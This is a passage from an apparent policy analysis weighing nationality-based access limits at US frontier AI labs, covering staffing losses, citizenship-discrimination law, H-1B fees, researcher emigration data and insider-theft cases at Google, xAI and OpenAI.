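A US-persons rule would also restrict managers who are on visas. If managers have the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, that would affect about 38 of the 125 teams. Oliver would be unable to read his team's code or judge whether a result was sound, and he would have little basis for deciding whom to promote. The lab could replace him with a US person, but it would lose the judgment it made him a manager for. Even if an exemption let him keep his access, he might have to give Mei tasks without telling her their purpose.

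The loss of specialists could do even more damage. If the lab's training system had 50 parts, and only two people understood each part well, the lab would expect to lose both experts on four or five parts under a US-persons rule and on about ten under a citizens-only rule. Those people might make up only 1 or 2 percent of the staff, but losing them could hold up a training run that needs every part to work. The risk would be greater if the most sought-after specialists are also the most likely to be immigrants. Meta's first 11 recruits to its Superintelligence Lab were all immigrants.

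These are illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured such losses at a frontier lab. They are a reason to think the headcount understates the harm from the three broad rules. The rule for sensitive roles would do less harm, because a lab could put those roles in separate teams under managers who have access.

### Why a lab cannot simply prefer citizens

US law generally forbids a lab from choosing on its own to hire only citizens. Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring. The Justice Department recognizes an exception where "a law, regulation, executive order or government contract" requires such discrimination, according to a statement quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Dept. of Justice wants to drop lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceX*.

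A lab with a classified contract can reserve the jobs under that contract for citizens, but it can't reject Priya for an ordinary research job on the grounds that she has only a green card. The ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect people on work visas in the same way, so a lab can more freely turn Mei away, for example by declining to sponsor her visa. If it turned away Chinese applicants as a group, though, it could face a national-origin discrimination claim.

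The Justice Department published guidance in 2023 on export controls and hiring discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Issues Guidance on Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* (2023) explains that employers cannot cite export controls as a reason to limit jobs to particular citizenships, immigration statuses or national origins. The law firm also advises employers to keep their export checks separate from the form that verifies a new employee's right to work.

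That guidance followed a settlement with General Motors. The department alleged that the company had illegally asked new hires who weren't US citizens for extra documents when it checked their right to work. GM avoided litigation by agreeing to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, according to JURIST's *DOJ reaches $365,000 settlement with General Motors in discrimination dispute* (2023). A lab that has to identify its foreign persons for export purposes could easily make the same mistake.

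SpaceX's alleged hiring practices were closer to a nationality limit. The Department of Justice sued the rocket company in 2023, alleging that its recruiters and senior officials had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs. Rocket companies handle a lot of export-controlled technology, but refugees and people with asylum are US persons, so in the department's view no law or contract required SpaceX to exclude them.

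No judge decided whether that was right. SpaceX argued that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was unconstitutional, and a federal court in Texas halted the proceedings while it considered the point. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the department moved to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means it can't bring the same claims again (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*). Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) confirmed in March that the case was over.

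The two cases make the law look weaker in practice than as written. A $365,000 penalty would be small for a frontier lab, and the government dropped the larger case. Still, the statute hasn't changed, and a later administration could enforce it more strictly. A lab that wants to limit access by citizenship has good reason to wait until a law or contract requires it.

### Visa limits and access limits

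A visa limit determines whether a person can come to the United States to work, while an access limit determines what that person may see after being hired. Julien, the French researcher, could have a valid visa and still be denied access to the weights. Priya no longer needs a visa, but a citizens-only rule would shut her out. An employer can pay a visa fee, but it couldn't buy an exemption from an access rule.

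The best-known visa limit is the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas that President Trump ordered in September 2025. The cost had been between $2,000 and $5,000, according to *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (Singh, 2026). The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas. Many of the labs' recruits come straight from US doctoral programs, so the fee mainly affects people the labs recruit directly from abroad.

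Federal judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. One upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, and another, in Massachusetts, struck it down in June 2026. In July, an appeals court in Boston refused to let the government collect the fee during its appeal, finding that the government was unlikely to win, as JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports. By October 1, a California judge had also thrown out the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had broken the rules for making regulations, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

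Trump nevertheless extended the order for another year in September 2026. As of late October, court orders still prevented the government from collecting the money, and appeals were pending in both the Massachusetts and Chamber of Commerce cases.

The administration is also trying to impose a fee through an ordinary regulation, which might avoid the procedural problem. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts toward the annual cap. This fee appears to cover foreign students who finish a US doctorate and join a lab, who are exempt from the first fee. An employer might have to pay both fees, a total of $203,265, for a recruit from abroad. TechNet, a trade association that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, has asked the government to withdraw the proposal.

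Nobody seems to have published a measurement of either fee's effect on hiring at AI labs. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a 92 percent drop in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to the labs, because a fee of this size hurts outsourcing firms far more. They bring in many workers at much lower salaries than a frontier lab pays.

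Visa policy can also change how many people an access rule excludes. Rahman reports that the government has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a program that is a key step toward many employment-based green cards. If that happened to a frontier lab, some of its employees would remain foreign persons for longer. The lab would become more like the example with many recent arrivals, where a US-persons rule does the most harm.

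The administration also proposes to end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing their jobs. Without it, Mei might have no time to find another US employer if an access rule left her with nothing to do and the lab let her go.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic mentioned immigration among the risks in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before its stock market listing. The company called talent "one of our most important advantages" and warned that immigration changes "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). It also warned that its public positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reports.

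The first warning is weak evidence of actual harm. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic wrote only that immigration changes "may" hurt recruitment. It gave no number of lost candidates. The second warning is less routine because it concerns retaliation against one company. Anthropic had already been in a public fight with the Pentagon that year, so its lawyers had some reason to take the possibility seriously.

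Anthropic raised similar concerns before the present administration. In a 2023 letter to the immigration authorities, it wrote that it had filled some advanced positions through the H-1B program, but that exceptional AI experts remained hard to hire because of a shortage of qualified Americans and the program's limits. An employer asking for more visas has an interest in describing a shortage, but the letter and the prospectus show that the company considers foreign recruitment important enough to raise with both regulators and investors.

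### A departure over statements about China

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," Yao wrote in a blog post that Metz and Tan quote. Yao believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with them too, but saw no way to stay.

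This is only one case, but it shows that a lab can lose a researcher partly because of its statements about China, even if it restricts no one's access. A rule that locked Chinese employees out of the main research would probably cause more departures. Metz and Tan also report that many Chinese researchers have trouble getting visas and are afraid to travel abroad in case officials won't let them back in. For someone in that position, an access rule could be the deciding reason to leave.

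Yao was also able to leave Anthropic for another US company. If a single lab adopted a nationality limit, many of the people it excluded could likewise join a nearby competitor. A government rule covering every US lab would remove that option, and excluded researchers would have to accept a lesser job, give up frontier work or leave the country.

### Whether pay or automation could make up for the loss

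Frontier labs have so much money that visa fees are unlikely to ruin them. A lab that recruited 50 researchers from abroad and paid both H-1B fees for each would spend about $10 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A lab that badly wants someone will pay the fees, but it still has to win an H-1B visa in the lottery or find another kind of visa.

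Money is less useful for offsetting an access rule. The lab could pay excluded researchers well to stay on less sensitive projects, and some would accept. Others would have offers to work on the best models elsewhere, perhaps in another country. The lab would have to replace those who left with people who qualify under the rule, and if the rule applied to every lab, they would all compete for the same people. Higher salaries would then mostly move Americans from one lab to another.

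The supply of American specialists is small compared with the losses in the example. Fry and Glennon's sample of new AI doctorates included about 170 natives a year. To replace the 450 people excluded by a citizens-only rule, one lab would have to hire every such graduate for more than two and a half years. The field has grown since those students graduated, and labs also hire people without doctorates, so the real shortage would be smaller. High pay should eventually draw more Americans into the field, but a doctorate takes several years.

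The more serious reply is that automation could make up for lost staff. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article reports that the company's revenue per employee rose about 371 percent in a year. That figure doesn't measure research, but it shows that a lab's revenue can grow much faster than its staff.

In the example, AI would have to take over 30 percent of the researchers' work before the 700 people who kept access under a US-persons rule could do the rest. Under a citizens-only rule, it would have to take over 45 percent. Some labs may reach those levels soon. But the calculation assumes that any researcher can replace any other, and that is least true of specialists. If the only two experts on part of the training system lose access, AI would have to replace those two. The lab would also have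 more AI work to check and fewer people who understand it.

Anthropic doesn't appear to think it has reached that point. In the same prospectus, it calls talent one of its main advantages and acknowledges that it has little experience managing large data center projects and will need to hire people with that experience.

Automation also wouldn't remove the restricted lab's disadvantage against a competitor with no nationality limit. The competitor could have equally good models and still employ all 1,000 researchers, while the restricted lab had 550 or 700. The disadvantage would end only when extra researchers no longer helped a lab improve its models faster.

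## Where researchers go when the United States restricts them

Researchers who lose access to a lab's main work might take another job in the United States or leave the country. Past restrictions give some idea of how many would leave and where they would go, although none barred people from frontier AI research.

### How many leading Chinese researchers stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best baseline. Its sample comes from the first MacroPolo talent tracker, which covered 675 authors of papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Exactly 100 of them had gone to college in China and were doing research at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

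Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of those at companies work for seven of the largest US technology firms, including Google and Meta. Three people founded startups.

The sample has only 100 people, so the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. It also begins in 2019, so it leaves out anyone who went home in 2018, when relations were already deteriorating. Even so, only about 2 percent of the group left each year, during a period of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and prosecutions of Chinese scientists.

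Sheehan and Zhuang didn't ask the 13 who left for their reasons, but they describe several factors that may have influenced the decision. Chinese students who needed to renew visas could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Some engineers said that US customs officers had seized and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. China had also become a much better place to do AI research, so people no longer had to live abroad and work in a second language to reach the frontier.

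Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, shows how hard it is to blame a departure on US policy. He finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, and Apple wanted to hire him. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he went home because he would have regretted never trying to start a company. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi models now compete with those of the US labs. The returnees may therefore matter more than one would expect of ten people. They include another startup founder, two leaders at Chinese technology giants and five professors at top universities.

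CSET found that about 87 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers on its list of leading US-based researchers still had a US affiliation in September 2022. Some also held posts abroad, so the share working only for US institutions was lower, at 73 to 85 percent depending on whether CSET ranked people by papers, citations or h-index. Most of the researchers were over 45, an age at which people are less likely to emigrate.

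*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed people who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019. It matched their dissertations to later publications and used author affiliations to tell where they worked. About 10 percent had left the United States within five years of graduating, and 25 percent within 15 years. Among AI graduates, between 20 and 30 percent had left within 15 years.

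Those percentages include American graduates, who are less likely to leave. The 15-year departure rate was about half the foreign share of each graduating class, so if only foreigners had left, about half of them would have left within 15 years. That figure is much worse for the labs than 87 percent. But the study covers only people who kept publishing, so it excludes many who stopped after joining a company. Its departure rates have also been stable for decades, which suggests that many of these people would have left under any policy.

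### More researchers stay in China from the start

The United States has had more trouble attracting new researchers from China than keeping those it already has. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41 percent of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States.

According to Carnegie's figures, people who went to college in China grew from 46 to 57 percent of the world's top AI researchers, and the proportion of them working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent. Multiplying the two shows that those who went to college in China and work there rose from about 26 to 39 percent of the world total. Roughly half of that increase came from China producing a larger share of the top researchers, and the other half from more of them working at home.

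Researchers who work in their home country may have never left, or may have studied abroad and returned. Carnegie emphasizes those who never left, and attributes their staying to both jobs in China's AI industry and tighter US visa rules for Chinese graduate students, without separating the effects of the two.

The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese-educated researchers working in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022. Carnegie puts the US net gain at 2,145 researchers and China's net loss at 1,729. But far fewer researchers seem to be moving there now. A Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026) found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

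News reports of a mass return to China often use broader figures. A Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article, Phoenix's *Chinese Talent Is No Longer Infatuated With America* (2026, title translated), reports that 570,600 Chinese students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 returned. Those numbers cover every subject and every foreign country, and most of the people who returned in 2025 had left in earlier years, so the figures don't show that AI researchers are quitting US labs. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) names individuals, but ten people from several fields can't establish the rate at which AI researchers leave.

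A nationality rule could lead more researchers to stay in China. A student in Beijing who expects a US lab to bar Chinese citizens from its main research has one more reason to accept an offer from Moonshot.

### What the China Initiative did

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese espionage and technology theft. It charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than spying, and many of the cases collapsed. The department ended the program in February 2022. Physics World reports that the department said people had come to see the program as treating US residents of Chinese origin as disloyal.

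In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues looked for an effect on departures by searching more than 200 million papers for people with Chinese surnames who began publishing in the United States and later listed an institution abroad. They found 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, including a 75 percent increase after the Initiative began. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* summarizes the results.

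The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong also rose, from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021. That works out to a fourfold increase, from about 430 people to about 1,760, while the number going elsewhere nearly doubled.

The Initiative can't account for the whole increase in departures. If the 75 percent figure compares 2021 with 2018, departures must have been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year before the program started, and that trend alone would have added about 21 percent by 2021. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the rest came from the pandemic or from China's spending on science. Life scientists made up more than 1,000 of the 2021 departures, so AI researchers were probably a small part of the total.

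The number of people who left was also modest compared with the number of newcomers. About 5,800 students from China earned US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. In the decade to 2015, about 87 percent of these graduates said they would stay. If the same share of the 2020 graduates stayed, they added roughly 5,000 people, nearly twice as many as left in 2021.

Xie's team also ran an online survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Fear was more common in engineering and computer science. The most upset scientists may have been the most likely to answer, which would make these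 percentages too high.

In the same survey, 61 percent of respondents had considered leaving the United States, but 89 percent still wanted to contribute to US leadership in science. A few thousand people actually left in 2021, so thinking about leaving is a poor predictor of doing it.

A restriction can do harm even if nobody leaves. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign funding. By July 2021 the inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the inquiries on life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China.

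Their design is stronger because it includes a comparison group. They compared 35,140 senior US scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with collaborators in China published about 2 percent fewer medical and life science papers than expected, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic.

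Citations could fall because the work got worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it. The study can't separate the two explanations, but its interviews support the first. Some scientists had lost access to students, equipment and partners in China, and switched to topics they thought less promising. The effect also spread far beyond the people under investigation, since universities with publicly reported cases did no worse than others.

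Jia and colleagues found signs that the scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely to leave the country, but so few left that nearly all of the measured damage came from those who stayed. A frontier lab could be harmed in a similar way if a nationality rule made its remaining Chinese-born staff, including US citizens, cautious about sharing ideas.

### Visa limits and jobs abroad

When companies can't bring foreign workers to the United States, they hire some of them elsewhere. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2020) linked H-1B visa records to data on the foreign offices of US multinationals. For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and those with the most international operations hired 0.9. Research jobs were the most affected, and most of the growth was in China, India and Canada.

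NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) describes the two tests behind these results from Glennon. The first used the sharp cut in the visa cap in 2004. After the cut, companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers increased employment at their foreign offices by 27 percent more than companies that had not. The second used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, in which luck helped decide how many workers a company got. Companies with larger shortfalls expanded more abroad. The NBER summary gives 0.3 foreign jobs for each unfilled position, compared with 0.4 in the paper's abstract.

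India and China gained because many of the workers came from there, and Canada gained because it is close by and admits skilled immigrants more easily. Microsoft moved more of its work to Vancouver, three hours from its headquarters near Seattle. Startups have a harder time opening a foreign office, and Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that they are more likely to fail if they can't hire immigrants.

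If visa limits prevented a lab from hiring 50 recruits, at these rates the lab would create 20 to 45 jobs abroad. The H-1B fees proposed since 2025 could have the same effect. A lab owned by a company with large foreign offices, such as Google, would probably be near the top of that range.

A lab could not avoid an access limit by moving a researcher abroad, as it often can with a visa limit. If export controls covered the weights, sending them to Canada would itself be an export, so a lab that moved Mei from San Francisco to Vancouver could employ her there only on work that the rule did not restrict. An access limit therefore gives her a reason to join a foreign company, whereas a visa limit often leaves a researcher working for the same US company in another country.

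### The case of Qian Xuesen

The most famous person to make such a move was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who came from China to study at MIT in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked on secret military projects during the Second World War and went to Germany in 1945 to question its rocket engineers. He held a security clearance although he was still a Chinese citizen. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship.

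In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. He could no longer do much of his work and decided to go back to China. Officials detained him and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the United States let him leave after talks with China over captured Americans. He took charge of China's new missile program the following year. China tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

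Qian's case shows that excluding a foreign expert can give a rival country the person it needs. Losing access alone can be enough to make someone want to leave, as it was for Qian, who had a professorship at Caltech and a family in California.

But Qian's case can't show how often this happens. People remember him because of what he did afterward, while histories of the Cold War are unlikely to mention a scientist who lost a clearance and stayed in the United States to teach. The case also doesn't show how much China gained, because the Soviet Union gave China missiles to copy in the 1950s, and China would surely have built its own eventually without Qian.

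The comparison with AI is also imperfect. China had very few rocket experts in 1955, so one outstanding scientist who could train others was enormously valuable. China now has more top AI researchers than the United States, so one more good researcher would help it little. But one who knew how a US lab trained its newest model could still save a Chinese competitor months of experiments.

### What China offers

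China has tried for decades to bring scientists home. Its best-known program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered researchers money and laboratories. Local governments now compete for returning entrepreneurs. Shenzhen gives some of them up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and a development zone in Beijing offers housing, office space and investment, according to Phoenix.

Pay at Chinese companies has also risen. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports pay packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year for elite specialists. Nearly 70 technical staff left the foundation model team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in a year, and about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent. Companies that recruit so hard from each other would presumably be glad to hire someone from OpenAI or Anthropic.

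Some returnees care less about money. One researcher, who had lived apart from his wife while studying at MIT, joined the Chinese lab Zhipu and said he had come back for her. An access rule would give researchers who already want to return for family less reason to put up with the separation.

Moving to China has drawbacks even for Chinese citizens. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on training new base models, so there are few jobs like those at a US frontier lab. As Sheehan and Zhuang point out, US companies also have much better access to advanced chips, so a researcher who moves to China may have less computing power.

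China has found foreigners harder to attract. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, but it still has trouble recruiting foreign AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). If a US lab excluded Oliver or Priya, China would probably not be their first choice.

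### Britain, Canada and Europe

People of most other nationalities would probably go to countries friendlier to the United States. Shvadron and colleagues studied US-trained scientists who graduated between 2015 and 2019. Of those who left the United States within five years, about half went to Asia and a third to Europe. About a fifth of them all went to China. In Sheehan and Zhuang's study, all 13 people who left were originally from China, and ten went back there.

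Britain has the best claim to a frontier lab outside the United States and China, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If Oliver went home to work at DeepMind, his knowledge would stay inside a US-owned company in an allied country. But Britain has only a small share of the world's AI researchers, as City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* notes, and could not quickly absorb hundreds more.

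Europe as a whole has become slightly more attractive to top AI researchers since 2022, according to Carnegie. Yet it keeps only 60 percent of the researchers it educates, compared with 89 percent for the United States, and Oxford and ETH Zurich have fallen out of Carnegie's ranking of the top institutions. A US company can easily open an office in Canada, but the share of departing US-trained scientists who move to the rest of North America, mainly Canada, has halved since the 1980s. Singapore and South Korea have gained ground. Two Singaporean universities are now in the top 20, and South Korea keeps 77 percent of its own talent.

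A ban on Chinese nationals, the narrowest nationality rule, would exclude the fewest people, but those who left would mostly go to China, the country the ban is meant to keep out. A US-persons rule would also exclude Britons, Indians and Canadians, many of whom would move to allied countries or go home to India, so the share going to China could be smaller.

### The knowledge that leaves with them

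Patent citations are a rough measure of how much a country gains when a scientist arrives. Shvadron and colleagues counted how often patents around the world cited the work of US-trained scientists who later left the United States. For papers written before they left, US patent owners accounted for about 70 percent of the citations and owners in the destination country accounted for 2 percent. For papers written afterward, the US share fell to 50 percent and the destination country's share rose to 10 percent.

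So the new country benefits, but the United States still gets five times as much use out of the emigrants' work, which is good evidence against treating every departure as a total loss. But it probably understates the loss to a frontier lab, because it concerns published science, which American companies can read wherever the author lives. If Mei joined Moonshot and it kept her discoveries secret, her old lab would learn nothing from them.

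She would also bring much of what she had learned in San Francisco. The law forbids her to take documents or disclose trade secrets, but she would still remember which approaches failed and could avoid repeating them.

A nationality rule stops excluded employees from learning the lab's future secrets. If Mei were a spy, that could more than justify the rule. If she were loyal, the rule would protect nothing and might push her to take what she already knew to a competitor. Whether a rule reduces the total loss of secrets depends on how many of the excluded employees would have stolen something and how many honest ones would leave because of it.

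Past behavior suggests that most would stay in the United States. In the example of the 1,000-researcher lab, a ban on nationals of listed countries excluded 180 people. If all of them were Chinese and behaved like Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about 18 would move to China over six years even without a ban. A 75 percent increase, like the one after the China Initiative began, would raise that to about 32, or 14 more.

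That figure may well be too low. The China Initiative frightened thousands of scientists, but nearly all of them kept their jobs, laboratories and students. An access rule would take all 180 people off the research they came to the United States to do. None of the studies measures how people respond to that, and Qian's reaction is a reason not to assume that they would stay as readily as scientists did under the China Initiative.

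## How much theft nationality limits would prevent

A nationality rule protects a lab only if some of the people it excludes would have stolen secrets and whoever wanted those secrets could not have got them another way. The evidence is a few court cases, some statistics on convicted spies, and much informed guesswork about what foreign intelligence services are doing.

### The case for limits

The best argument for limits is that a foreign government can pressure even loyal researchers through their families. Suppose Mei, the invented Chinese engineer on a work visa, likes her job and doesn't want to help Beijing. Then a security officer visits her parents in China and asks what their daughter is working on. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to support intelligence work, and the people who enforce it can easily reach her parents. A background check at hiring couldn't have found this pressure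 because it hadn't started. A colleague whose whole family lives in Ohio may be open to bribery or blackmail, but he has no relatives in China for officials to threaten.

Foreign governments can also be patient. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes espionage organizations with more than 1,000 staff, which could spend years recruiting people at every level of a lab while their hackers attacked its network.

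The consultancy Gladstone AI reported in April 2025 that the labs were badly exposed. Arnold, who relies on the report, writes that Chinese human and electronic spying probably already reaches model weights and architectures. Gladstone also found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center, and that Chinese-made parts could give attackers a way in. Gladstone had unusual access to insiders, so its judgment deserves some weight, but the claim about spying is still an estimate. Several of the weaknesses in the report also have nothing to do with who works at the lab.

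Arnold also complains that prosecutions catch spies only after they have got in. A nationality rule has the advantage of acting before anything is stolen, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the thief.

Supporters of stricter security differ on how to treat foreign staff. Arnold, who wants clearances for staff on the most dangerous models, also supports the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for extreme vetting and clearances in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Neither asks for a ban by nationality, but officials discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models before the June 2026 executive order.

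AI Frontiers warns that background checks might be impossible to complete for a large share of the people a secret national AI project would want, because nearly half of top researchers come from China. That is MacroPolo's worldwide figure for 2022, and the share at US institutions was about 38 percent.

One weakness of the argument about relatives is that the pressure depends on where a person's family lives. A citizens-only rule would admit Wei, the naturalized citizen with parents in Chengdu, even though she is as exposed to that pressure as Mei. It would also exclude a Chinese citizen whose parents had moved to Vancouver. The clearance process matches the actual risk more closely because it includes questions about relatives, but it does so by turning away some US citizens.

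### Linwei Ding at Google

Of the three best-known cases at companies with frontier labs, only Linwei Ding's has produced a conviction. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, including chip designs.

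A grand jury indicted him in March 2024. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, then added three more, along with seven counts of economic espionage, as The Wire China reports. Economic espionage is the more serious crime because it requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

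On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the others. He found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that Ding meant to give officials anything (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

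Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The surviving verdicts establish that he stole trade secrets, but not that China's government asked for them or received them.

Whether Ding was working for Beijing or for himself may matter less to a lab than it did in court, because a ban on Chinese nationals would have kept him away from the files either way.

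### The xAI suit against Xuechen Li

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California in August 2025. The company alleged that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI, after selling about $7 million of xAI stock. It also said he had admitted taking files. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

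This is a civil suit, so it can lead to damages or a court order but not to a conviction. A temporary order protects a company while the court considers its claim and does not mean the judge has found that a theft occurred.

If xAI's allegations are true, Li was taking its secrets to another American lab. A nationality rule might have stopped him, depending on his citizenship, but an American engineer with the same job offer would have had the same reason to copy the files. Labs constantly hire from each other, and this kind of loss has little to do with foreign governments.

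### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan is a Saudi national who became a US permanent resident in 2020, according to court documents cited by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). He worked as an engineer at Meta and a startup before OpenAI hired him in July 2025.

OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room around September 30, 2026, and the FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him only with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, as ABC News'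 *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports.

In a later filing, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They said he had booked a one-way flight there for October 12, and that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight after the arrest. His lawyers replied that 96 of his 138 airline bookings since January 2021 were one-way, and submitted 46 letters of support.

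Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). At that hearing, Tse questioned an offer from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to pay whatever bond the court set (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). On November 24, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said (AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)).

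The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defense was treating their investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The case is still pending, and no court has found him guilty.

Senior officials called the arrest a matter of national security the day they announced it, but the complaint doesn't allege spying. Arguments for nationality limits that cite the case should rely only on the actual charge. If more serious charges follow, the case will become much stronger evidence for them.

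### Which rules would have kept them out

The table applies the four rules from the 1,000-researcher lab example to each of the three men, as if a lab had enforced each rule from the day it hired him.

| Rule | Ding | Li | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Excluded | Excluded unless he is a US citizen | Excluded |
| US persons only | Excluded only if he had no green card | Depends on his immigration status | Admitted |
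| No nationals of listed countries | Excluded if the list includes China | Depends on his nationality | Admitted unless the list includes Saudi Arabia |
| Citizens only in sensitive roles | Possibly admitted | Depends on his role and citizenship | Probably admitted to ordinary work |

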